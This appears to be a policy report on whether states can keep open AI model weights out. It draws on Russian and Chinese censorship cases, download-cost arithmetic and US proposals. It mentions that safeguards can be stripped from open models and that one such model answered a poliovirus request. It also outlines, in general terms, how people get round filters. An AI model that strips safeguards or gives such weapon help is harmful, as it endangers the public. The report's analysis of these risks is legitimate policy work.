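Russia's block on Telegram also weakened its older blocks. Daily use of Instagram, which Russia blocked in 2022, rose by 19% between January and May, to 7.4 million people, and use of the chat service Discord rose by 21%. Igor Demidov, who runs a digital advertising agency, told Коммерсантъ that the restrictions on Telegram had pushed people to install circumvention tools, which also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. China's block on Instagram in 2014 had the same effect.

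### VPN apps and the app stores

A state can restrict software by putting pressure on the company that runs an app store. Apple told two American senators that it removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017. iPhone owners in China can still get VPN apps by signing in with an account registered abroad. Google's store does not operate in China, so Android users already relied on Chinese stores or on files they downloaded themselves. Nobody seems to have measured VPN use carefully enough before and after the removals to show how they affected it.

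Russia now uses this method more than any other country. Human Rights Watch, citing Apple's transparency report, says that Apple removed 1,213 apps at the Russian government's request in 2025, nearly 60% of all such removals worldwide. Of these, 468 were "utility" apps, the category that includes VPNs, so the number of VPNs removed was below 468.

In March 2026 Apple removed another group of apps, including Streisand, V2Box, v2RayTun and Happ. Users load these apps with the settings of any server they have bought or built, so removing one affects the customers of many VPN services as well as people with private servers. In its notice to v2RayTun, Apple cited a demand from Roskomnadzor and said that the app "included content that is illegal in Russia". When Human Rights Watch asked about the policy, Apple replied that defying lawful orders could leave it unable to run its store in Russia at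 all, and that this would be worse for users.

Google has resisted more. Roskomnadzor has repeatedly told it to remove hundreds of VPN apps, and in February 2026 a Russian court fined it 22.8 million roubles (about $300,000) for failing to do so. Google is large enough to ignore such a fine indefinitely. The state could block the store, and Human Rights Watch reports that both companies were apparently blocked in July. But Google Play still had 83.6 million users in September, only 3.1% fewer than a year earlier, according to Vedomosti's *Месячная аудитория RuStore за год выросла на 17%* (2026).

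The removals have not visibly reduced VPN use in Russia. In the Levada Centre's surveys, the share of VPN users stayed level between early 2025 and March 2026, while Apple was removing hundreds of apps. The surveys cannot show whether the share would have risen without the removals. Removals should work best on iPhones, whose owners have few other sources of apps, but the published results do not separate iPhone owners from Android owners, who have many.

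Apple removed Max, an app the Russian state was pushing people to use, in June 2026, and Google Play dropped it in July. The company still claims an average of more than 109 million monthly users in the third quarter, according to Коммерсантъ. Because the figure is the company's own and the app had state support, it shows little about what a removal does to an app that the state opposes. It does show that an app can stay in use without either store. People who had already installed Max could keep using it, and Android owners could get it from RuStore, a Russian store whose audience grew by 17% in a year to 73 million.

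Removal probably does more damage over time, because the store stops updating the app. A messaging app can keep working for a while without updates, but a VPN has to keep changing how it disguises its traffic, so an old version may stop working the next time the filter improves.

### GitHub in China

GitHub is a closer parallel to a host of model weights. GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, recorded the January 2013 block day by day in *GitHub blocked in China*. On 18 January the firewall began breaking connections to GitHub's subdomains, where individual projects keep their pages. The main site stayed reachable because it served only encrypted pages, which the keyword filter could not read at the time. A day later the firewall added the main site's name to its keyword list, but people who typed the full secure address still got through. On 21 January it began forging DNS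 answers for every GitHub name, which made the site unreachable until 23 January for anyone who did not know a way around the forgery.

The reason for the block is unknown. One survey of censorship techniques attributes it to a single repository, but GreatFire considered several explanations and described all of them as speculation. One involved browser add-ons that programmers had written before the new year holiday, which kept reloading the state railway's booking site until a train ticket appeared. A popular add-on loaded files from GitHub, and on the day the block began, the industry ministry ordered browser companies to remove such add-ons.

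If that was the cause, the authorities had to block millions of other programs to block one small one, because GitHub was encrypted. Chinese programmers depended on the site for their work, and China ranked fourth among countries by visits to it. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, criticised the block in a post on the social network Weibo that was reposted over 78,000 times, according to The Next Web (2013). GreatFire's *China, GitHub and the man-in-the-middle* concluded that the site "may just be too important to block".

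A few days later, someone tried a third option. For about an hour on the evening of 26 January, Chinese users who opened GitHub received a false security certificate that would have let the sender read their traffic. Browsers displayed warnings, but GreatFire estimated that about half of the browsers in use in China let people dismiss them with one click. Reading encrypted traffic this way would allow a state to block a single file on a large site, but it is easy to notice, and browser makers have since made such warnings much harder to dismiss.

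### Hugging Face in China

China blocked Hugging Face, which is to AI models roughly what GitHub is to code. Rest of World (2024) dates the block to 7 May 2023, using data from a measurement system called GFWeb. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* (L-Squared, 2023) reports that a user complained the next day and service soon resumed, but that the site had been inaccessible again since at least 12 September. Perhaps the firewall's rule lapsed over the summer, or it blocked only some connections at first. In October, Hugging Face confirmed "regrettable accessibility issues" to Matsakis (2023), in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*, and said it could do little about government regulations.

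China gave no reason. L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, thought the likely cause was the rules on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services offered to the public to follow existing limits on speech, and Hugging Face let anyone try models that did not follow those limits. The rules would explain the later outage but not the one in May, when they were still a draft.

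GitHub was also unreachable for a few days that October but came back, while Hugging Face did not. In Interconnected's *China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI*, a former GitHub employee expresses shock that two such similar sites were treated so differently. One difference may be that fewer people noticed the Hugging Face block. In the main discussion of it on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, the top answer had about 1,000 upvotes before it disappeared. Its writer, an engineer in Beijing, had spent weeks calling and emailing government offices, which passed him from one to another. The political climate had also changed in ten years, and many of the people who needed Hugging Face most, at companies and universities, had lawful access to a VPN.

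Everyone else had domestic alternatives, but these were limited in 2023. Alibaba's ModelScope claimed over 1,000 models at the end of July, when Hugging Face had more than 200,000. Baidu's AI Studio required contributors to use Baidu's own programming framework. Companies were reluctant to put their models on a competitor's site. A search for Llama, Meta's open-weight model, returned about 200 results on Gitee, the Chinese equivalent of GitHub, compared with more than 9,000 on Hugging Face.

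Mirrors restored much of the lost access. Volunteers run one called HF-Mirror, which copies the files on Hugging Face to a server that people in China can reach without a VPN. Programmers can download models from it with their usual software after changing one setting. The copies work as well as the originals because models are fixed files. Hugging Face's live demonstrations are harder to replace because they run on its own servers. Users on *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, a thread on the company's forum, say that the address hosting these demonstrations has also become unreachable, but they offer no measurements.

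Chinese companies publish their best-known models on Hugging Face, a site that the public in China cannot open. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from the site, more than American ones, according to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙, 2026). In 2023, one commenter predicted that the block meant China would "inevitably be behind" in AI. Webster puts the leading open Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones. The block could still have slowed students and hobbyists, who don't appear in these comparisons.

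None of this tests a ban on weights, because China never tried to keep the files out. It blocked a foreign host it could not supervise, but let people get the same files from the mirror and domestic sites, which it could supervise. In July 2026, Webster notes, Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness". To remove the files, a government would also have had to act against ModelScope, the mirror and everyone who already had a copy.

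### What makes software easy or hard to keep out

A filter has the most chances to block software that depends on a live server. Telegram needs a connection to work, so the TSPU devices could interfere each time someone opened it, and daily use halved. Hosted AI models are vulnerable in the same way, although TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* (2026) describes a thriving trade in China in resold access to American models. Model weights need a connection only for the download. A filter that let one attempt in twenty through would make Telegram nearly unusable, but it would only delay someone willing to keep trying to download the weights.

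A VPN app needs updates to keep getting past a filter that changes, but model weights downloaded before a ban will work just as well afterwards. AI models improve quickly, however, so a ban that stopped new releases from spreading could gradually leave people with outdated models. That would matter less if the ban were meant to keep people from getting a particular dangerous capability, since an old model that had it would still work.

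The size of model files helps a state block them, but it helps less with smaller models. Global Times' *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026), a Chinese state media article, cites a Hugging Face report on the largest open models released each month. The largest Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The largest American model had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months. If each parameter takes one byte, the largest Chinese model is about 2.8 terabytes and a 130-billion-parameter model is 130 gigabytes. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the larger file takes two and a half days to download and the smaller one about three hours. At the speed to which Russia slowed Twitter in 2021, the larger file would take almost five years.

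A download of several terabytes from abroad is also easy to notice. But the file fits on one portable hard drive, which no network filter can inspect. People could download it in pieces too, and a filter would have to slow nearly every foreign connection to stop them. Large models also have fewer potential users. Webster says the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, which limits them mostly to organisations that a government can identify and fine. Small models run on an ordinary computer, and their files are about the size of a film.

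The number of hosts probably matters most to whether a country can block weights. Apple's store is almost the only source of apps for most iPhones, so its cooperation is worth a lot to Roskomnadzor. Google's refusal mattered less than it might seem, since Android users can get apps from many other sources. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosts nearly three million public models, does stop casual users, but anyone who has a model can host it elsewhere. A ban would also have to deal with modified versions. Other developers have built more than 300,000 models on top of Qwen alone, according to the Qwen team at Alibaba.

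Large hosts gain some protection from the lawful material they carry. GitHub survived in 2013 because blocking one project meant blocking the rest, and Chinese companies noticed the disruption within days. Hugging Face had less of this protection in 2023, and domestic sites have since made it easier to do without. A state could block a small site that carries only banned models without inconveniencing anyone else, but such sites are easy to replace, just as Russian VPN companies replace their servers.

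## What would a strictly enforced ban on model weights have to do?

A government could enforce a ban on model weights in seven steps, starting with a few AI companies and ending with anyone who owns a hard drive. It could stop at any step. At each one, some people could still get the weights, and the government would have to monitor people it had not monitored before.

Kimi K3 is a useful example because American officials have considered restricting it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, it scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. American officials quickly accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it had trained K3 on the answers of another model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied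 it, and Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought Fable 5 had come out too recently to have had much effect on K3.

### Developers, hubs and cloud companies

The easiest step is to stop developers in the country from publishing new weights, since few companies can train a strong model. China already requires any company, foreign or domestic, to pass a government review of a model's content controls before offering it to the public. The United States created a licence requirement in January 2025 for exporting the weights of advanced closed models. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but according to National Law Review, it never deleted the text and could revive it without notice. The department can also act by letter, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users without publishing anything in the Federal Register, the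 government's official journal.

Neither internet filtering nor a VPN ban would have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 in Beijing. To prevent publication, the state would have to watch only a small number of AI laboratories, unless the ban also covered modified versions of their models. Programmers publish huge numbers of modified versions, and Alibaba's Qwen models alone are the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

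The government could then order model hubs to remove the files. Copyright holders already make American websites take down material, and Apple removes apps at Roskomnadzor's request. Hugging Face is an American company, so it would have to remove Moonshot AI's official copy. But Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone copy, publish and distribute the weights. Another Hugging Face account already stores Moonshot AI's description of K3, which suggests that someone has re-uploaded the model, and NVIDIA lists K3 in its own catalogue.

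To keep the model off its site, Hugging Face would have to check every upload, including those in private storage. Comparing files with the banned originals would miss a version that someone had compressed or trained a little further, so the checks would have to be more intrusive. Everyone who uploads a model would be subject to this new monitoring. Hubs abroad could ignore the order, and Moonshot also publishes on Alibaba's ModelScope in China.

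Many companies pay someone else to run a model instead of downloading its weights. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). A provider that sells access to a particular model knows what it is running and could easily stop. A company that rents out whole machines usually doesn't know what its customers are running, so it would have to inspect their work.

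The closest existing system is an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users (Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting American chips that they can't buy, so it only covers who the customer is. A weight ban would also have to check which model the customer runs, and businesses could still avoid that check by using their own machines or a provider abroad. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, warned that scaring the large cloud companies away from Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers" (The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*).

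### Foreign sites and VPNs

If foreign hubs kept hosting the banned weights, the government would have to order internet providers to block those hubs. China blocks Hugging Face but lets people get the same files from a mirror and from domestic sites. A strictly enforced ban would also have to block mirrors and any small site set up to share a single model. The providers' filtering equipment would have to check the address or name of every site anyone visited, which would extend monitoring to all internet users.

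Some American public bodies restrict downloads on their own networks. *EO 46*, an early 2025 order from Virginia's governor, forbids anyone to download or use DeepSeek's apps over state-run wireless networks. This is a weak precedent for a national block because Virginia was setting rules only for its own property.

People could get round a national block with a VPN, so the next step would be to suppress VPNs. Russia tries harder to do this than any other country, yet about two in five Russian adults were still using a VPN in April 2026. A government looking for model weights would have one advantage over Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, because it could ignore people who use a VPN to read the news and look for customers who pull hundreds of gigabytes through one foreign address. This could expose someone downloading Kimi K3, but a small model would be harder to spot because it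 takes up about as much data as an evening of high-quality video. Companies that back up their files abroad would also look suspicious. The state would end up watching remote workers and the customers of hosting companies, and shoppers as well if it copied Russia's order that apps report VPN use.

### Copies inside the country

Once someone in the country has the file, they can share it with others there without sending it across the border. People often share large files with BitTorrent, in which everyone downloading a file also sends pieces of it to others. China's border equipment can't interfere with this traffic when both users are in the country. Russia's TSPU devices are close enough to customers to do so, at least when the traffic passes through one of them.

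Copyright holders have the closest thing to a working system for policing this kind of sharing. Their agents join a public group that is sharing a film, record the other members' addresses, and send warnings or sue. The same method would work against a public group sharing K3, but not against a private link or a direct transfer between two offices. To catch those, the state would need to monitor everyone who sends files, either through messaging companies that can read what their users send, as WeChat's owner can, or through scanning software on people's own devices.

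Last, the ban would have to deal with weights carried on drives and copies that people already have. Kimi K3 fits on a portable hard drive, and a small model fits on a memory stick. Customs officers could search luggage, but an encrypted file looks the same whatever it contains. Countries that ban the possession of child abuse images don't search every computer for them. They rely on tips, undercover work and evidence from other cases.

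Many copies could exist by the time a ban started. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), the page for an earlier family of one-trillion-parameter models, shows 220,000 downloads for one version and 96,300 for another. Fewer people than that have the files, since one company's servers may download them repeatedly, but even a small fraction of that number would be too many to trace without the holders' help.

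The United States has tried to remove existing copies only from government work. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, including products that other companies had built with DeepSeek's technology. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many contractors must now make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in government work, and report anything they find within three business days. Contractors have a reason to obey because they want to keep their contracts, but the government has no similar leverage over a student with a copy on her laptop.

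### What the United States has proposed

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, introduced on 29 January 2025, is the broadest proposal. It would ban the import of any AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. "Technology" includes software, cloud services and hard drives made for AI. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban would face the penalties in export control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

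Hubs, cloud companies and individual users could all break this law. But the bill defines exporting without defining importing, so a court might have to decide whether a download counts as an import. The bill would also ban exports of AI technology to China, which could affect American developers who publish their own weights, since people in China can download them. The section with the two bans contains no exception for published files, although the Commerce Department would have 90 days to write regulations and might add one.

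*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, summarises the rest of the bill as bans on joint research and on investment in Chinese AI. Neither the summary nor the import ban mentions blocking websites or VPNs. The bill would therefore make a download illegal without giving the state any new way to stop it. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could weaken American AI. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists it as introduced and referred to the Judiciary Committee, with no amendments.

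Officials weighed narrower measures after the release of Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, citing Axios, these included a sanctions list for Chinese laboratories, security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and legal liability on American companies hosting Chinese models. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. One source close to the government expected no outright ban and described "slower and more durable" pressure through procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public campaigns. Just Security reports that officials also considered declaring a national emergency to restrict commercial dealings involving Chinese models.

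Hosting liability would apply directly to hubs and cloud companies, without a network filter. Trade lists would do much less to keep weights out. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List can't normally buy American goods and technology without a licence, which the department presumes it will refuse. A listing can make it harder for a Chinese company to train new models, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading those it has already released.

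Financial sanctions would go further because they can forbid all dealings with the company. Moonshot's licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with it, and sanctions could make that agreement illegal. Sanctions would have less effect on people who download the weights for free. American emergency powers also exempt "informational materials", and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block Donald Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights qualify.

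Other opponents of a ban want to regulate all models alike. Just Security favours testing every capable model, Chinese or American, for risks such as helping with cyber attacks and biological weapons, and keeping any that fail off the American market. Anthropic has also called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. But if Moonshot declined the tests, or K3 failed them, the government would have to decide how strictly to keep the weights out, and would have to take the same steps as under a ban.

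### What had been adopted by December 2026

The main restriction in force on Chinese models was the DHS order, which named only DeepSeek. It had been in force for months when the department made it public on 19 October. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* says that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed it on 24 July, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. The order does not cover the Defense Department's purchases, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. DHS also encouraged agencies to monitor traffic into and out of their networks until they had removed all DeepSeek products (ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*).

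Some public bodies had banned DeepSeek earlier, including the Commerce Department, the Navy and New York State (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*). In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cyber security agency accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their warning did not forbid anyone to use the models.

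Trade measures had not reached the model developers either. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Commerce resumed adding companies in November with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms. In mid-November, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company but were discussing whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Qwen, and the government was also using Qwen on a website for searching proposed federal regulations.

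The November rule on data centres may have more effect on the next Chinese models than any of these measures. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that guidance issued on 1 December requires some operators already serving Chinese customers to get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to about the middle of 2027. The rule has no effect on weights that are already public.

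In early December, an American company with no government contracts could still lawfully download and run Kimi K3, and could sell access to it within the terms of Moonshot's licence.

### How long a download takes and what it costs

The size of a weight file depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one. Developers often publish weights with 16 or 8 bits per parameter, and users compress them later with some loss of quality. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4 bits, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At 4 bits, or half a byte, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes.

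The released files are somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from the storage format, which normally adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, bringing the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a proportionally similar overhead.

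| | Kimi K3 at exactly 4 bits | Kimi K3 as released | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 1.4 terabytes | 1.56 terabytes | 15 gigabytes |
| Download at 100 megabits per second | 31 hours | 35 hours | 20 minutes |
| Download at 150 kilobits per second | 2.4 years | 2.6 years | 9 days |
| Cost at €2.50 a gigabyte | €3,500 | €3,900 | €38 |

Russia throttled Twitter to the slower speed in 2021. The price is roughly what Iranians paid for black-market VPN data during the 2026 shutdown. At that price, K3 would cost far more than most individuals would spend, though a company that wanted it could easily pay. The small model, a 15-gigabyte file, would cost an Iranian on the minimum wage about 90 hours' pay.

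Russia's proposed charge on foreign mobile data would widen the gap. At the highest rate discussed in spring 2026, downloading K3 by phone would add about $2,800 to the bill. The small model would barely fit within the free monthly allowance, and only if the customer used no other foreign data.

### The chance that one copy gets in

Suppose that *n* people try to download a banned file and that each has the same probability *p* of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one person's result doesn't affect anyone else's, the probability that they all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one copy gets in is therefore

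1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the filter stops 99 attempts in 100, *p* is 1%. After 69 attempts, the chance that at least one copy has got in is about 50%, and after 1,000 it is over 99.99%. To keep that chance below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the filter would have to stop all but about one attempt in 20,000. The national filters that outside researchers have measured fall far short of that. In one German team's test, China's QUIC filter failed to act on 5% of attempts that used a forbidden name.

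A state gains little when a model is split into many files, because a downloader can keep the files that arrive and retry the rest. If K3 came in 100 files and each attempt to download a file had a 1% chance of success, a downloader who tried each file 1,000 times would have a more than 99% chance of getting them all.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, because they all face the same filter. If 1,000 people use the same VPN protocol and the state learns to recognise it, they all fail together. In the extreme case, the 1% is the chance that the state has overlooked the protocol entirely, so 1,000 attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one. Ten different methods, each with its own 1% chance, would raise the chance of at least one success to only about 10%. For a given average success rate, shared failures always make the formula overstate the risk. This happened in Iran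 in January 2026, when almost no traffic crossed the border for several days and nearly everybody failed at once, whatever tool they used.

But such a filter would have to keep working for years. Iran reconnected to the internet, and a Chrome update opened an unplanned gap in China's QUIC filter. If a filter had a 1% chance each week of developing such a gap, the chance of at least one gap in five years would be about 93%. People would also tell each other when they found one, so many copies could come in during the same week. Even a perfect network filter would not change a traveller's chances of bringing the weights in on a drive.

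The formula covers only the first copy. The first copy is what matters if the ban is meant to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands, but one smuggled copy does almost no harm if the ban is meant to stop American businesses from depending on Chinese models.

### Why a copy is not yet a usable model

Someone who has K3's weights still needs a computer that can run them. Part of the model is divided into 896 sub-networks, called experts, and it uses 16 of them to process each token, or fragment of text. The model therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. But the choice of experts changes from token to token, so the computer has to keep all of them in fast memory, which takes about 1.5 terabytes.

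Thunder Compute, which rents out cloud computers, says that this rules out running K3 on any single machine, but that seems too strong. Dell lists one of its server models as compatible with K3, and the eight Nvidia chips in that server have more than two terabytes of memory in total. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, though. Thunder Compute also says that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for serving K3 to customers, but that recommendation concerns speed for many users at once.

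A patient user can get by with less. One post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, describes running Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, on a machine with 384 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The post gives a cost of $3,500 to $4,500 for the machine and a speed of about ten tokens a second. This required compressing the model to about 2 bits per parameter, which usually makes its answers worse. At 2 bits, K3 would take up about 700 gigabytes, so it would need roughly twice the memory. The post is a hobbyist's estimate, not a careful test, but it suggests that an enthusiast could run a model of this size slowly for several thousand dollars.

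A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, fits in the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card or a well-equipped laptop. People can run it without renting a machine, so restrictions on cloud companies would not stop them.

Hardware requirements therefore help the state most with the largest models. Most people with a smuggled copy of K3 would have to rent a server to use it properly, and a government can regulate the companies that rent servers out. It can also ask why a small firm has bought a machine with eight of Nvidia's most expensive chips. But a person with access to such a machine could use K3's answers to train a much smaller model and share that instead, which would be weaker but would spread easily.

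People can also use K3 without having the file. A company abroad can run the model and sell access through a website. A question and its answer take up only a few kilobytes, so even a slow VPN would be enough.

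## Does a ban on weights have to end in a national firewall?

None of the American proposals so far would set up a national filter or ban VPNs. People worry that a weight ban would lead there anyway. This could happen because the ban needs a firewall to work, or because a government embarrassed by leakage builds one even though the ban could work without it. Writers on open-weight models in 2026 mostly discussed the first possibility.

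### Nonproliferation or resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think that any attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would either fail or become steadily more invasive. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, international inspections and sometimes military force, and it was at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months.

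Restricting access therefore gains a few months at most. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open-weight models, then restrict access to hosted ones, and set up a licensing system to decide what companies could release. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a slippery slope and ask supporters of the early steps to say in advance where they would stop.

This slippery-slope argument ends with officials controlling what researchers and companies may publish. That is a serious objection to a ban, but such control would not require a national firewall, because a country could license every AI developer without inspecting anyone's internet traffic.

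Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Software that finds security flaws automatically has been free to download for years. Attackers could use it, but it became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. An AI model might help someone plan a biological attack, but that person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI.

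Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that defenders will keep this advantage in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years, as it did with Covid vaccines. If he is right, resilience could come too late, but a ban would be no easier to enforce. Amodei is also not asking for a ban on open weights as a category.

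Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that resilience needs many agencies to spend money and work together, which the American government does badly. A president can act alone to restrict a few companies, which makes restriction tempting even where it works less well.

### Enforcement that stops at companies

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, says in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that partial enforcement would be enough. He calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. He wants the government to test every capable model, and he points out that the tests would mean little if it could not ban the ones that failed.

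MacCarthy argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He says ordinary companies would avoid an outlawed model as they avoid stolen credit cards. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people still break those laws.

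His claim about hubs and cloud companies is too strong, because people can also get the file from a foreign mirror or a friend's hard drive. It is more convincing for the largest models, which few people can run without renting a server. Guns are poor evidence about files because they are physical objects. Narrow filters have been enough for child abuse images, but very few people want those. Many people want films, and copyright law has not stopped them from sharing pirated copies. Demand for an outlawed model might be closer to either, depending on how useful the model was and how good the lawful alternatives were.

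Users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so a realistic test would also have to assume that someone will. More open models would then fail and be banned. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus. It answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked. MacCarthy notes that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them.

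MacCarthy thinks the main gap is offshore, where the United States can't easily enforce its laws. He would close it through an agreement with China, which already cooperates with the United States against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He also proposes requiring safety tests for any model sold in the American market, to give China a reason to negotiate.

### Regulating chips instead of files

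The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the controls on the chips that companies use to train AI. Under its 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly track AI chips and limit how fast companies develop more powerful models. Critics said this would require a global surveillance state. Scott Alexander disputed that on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

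Alexander compares the chip rules with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients but barely affect anyone else. Chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies, so they should be easier to inspect. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly required chipmakers to check their customers' identities, and hardly anyone noticed.

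He contrasts this with the ban on cocaine, which led to police raids, street searches and drug cartels. A ban on weights would resemble both. Producing a powerful new model is more like making Xanax, since only a few large companies can do it. Distributing the weights is more like selling cocaine, except that anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing.

Alexander does not claim that chip rules could control copies. Plan A would stop big companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models after 2030, but it would not try to find existing ones or check people's computers. This part of his argument applies to weights only for models that nobody has published yet, and only if China takes part. If Chinese companies kept publishing, he thinks an American order to stop hosting their models would not be very effective.

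Alexander also considers whether the United States would need a firewall to keep out foreign software. He says that in practice the government threatens foreign companies, and they block American users themselves. This may work for a company that sells access to a model, because it can turn away American users each time they connect, but it works less well for weights, because anyone may have copied the file to another site, and some of those sites have no US business to lose. Alexander notes that people could get round the blocks with a VPN, and that those with the skills to run an open-weight model are the most likely to manage it.

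Plan A tries to make up for the loss of open weights by requiring companies to publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough chips could build comparable ones. Alexander mainly worries that a government might adopt the ban but drop this requirement. The plan's supporters don't seem to think the ban is essential. In the replies to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, one of the plan's authors wrote that the plan "would still work OK" without the ban. When someone objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, another reply from the plan's side agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

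### Harm from a ban that works

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a ban would do damage even if companies obeyed it. In *6 months to live for open models*, written just before Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, Lambert (2026) expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay any open model well above the level of the best ones then available. He argues that a ban would eventually ruin American businesses that host and adapt open models, because they depend on getting better ones, and that bad actors could still use the banned models if China did not ban them too. He concludes that only a global agreement could cap open models.

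Other opponents stress what American companies would lose. According to the Atlantic Council, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other signatories wrote on 22 July 2026 that cutting off Chinese models would be a "tax on intelligence". They cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate, and cites the higher prices that followed American tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

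Two days later, the companies that signed Nvidia's letter added a security argument. They conceded that nobody can recall released weights, but said that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model after its break-in supports their argument for cyber attacks, but doesn't show that it holds for viruses, where Amodei expects the attacker to have the advantage.

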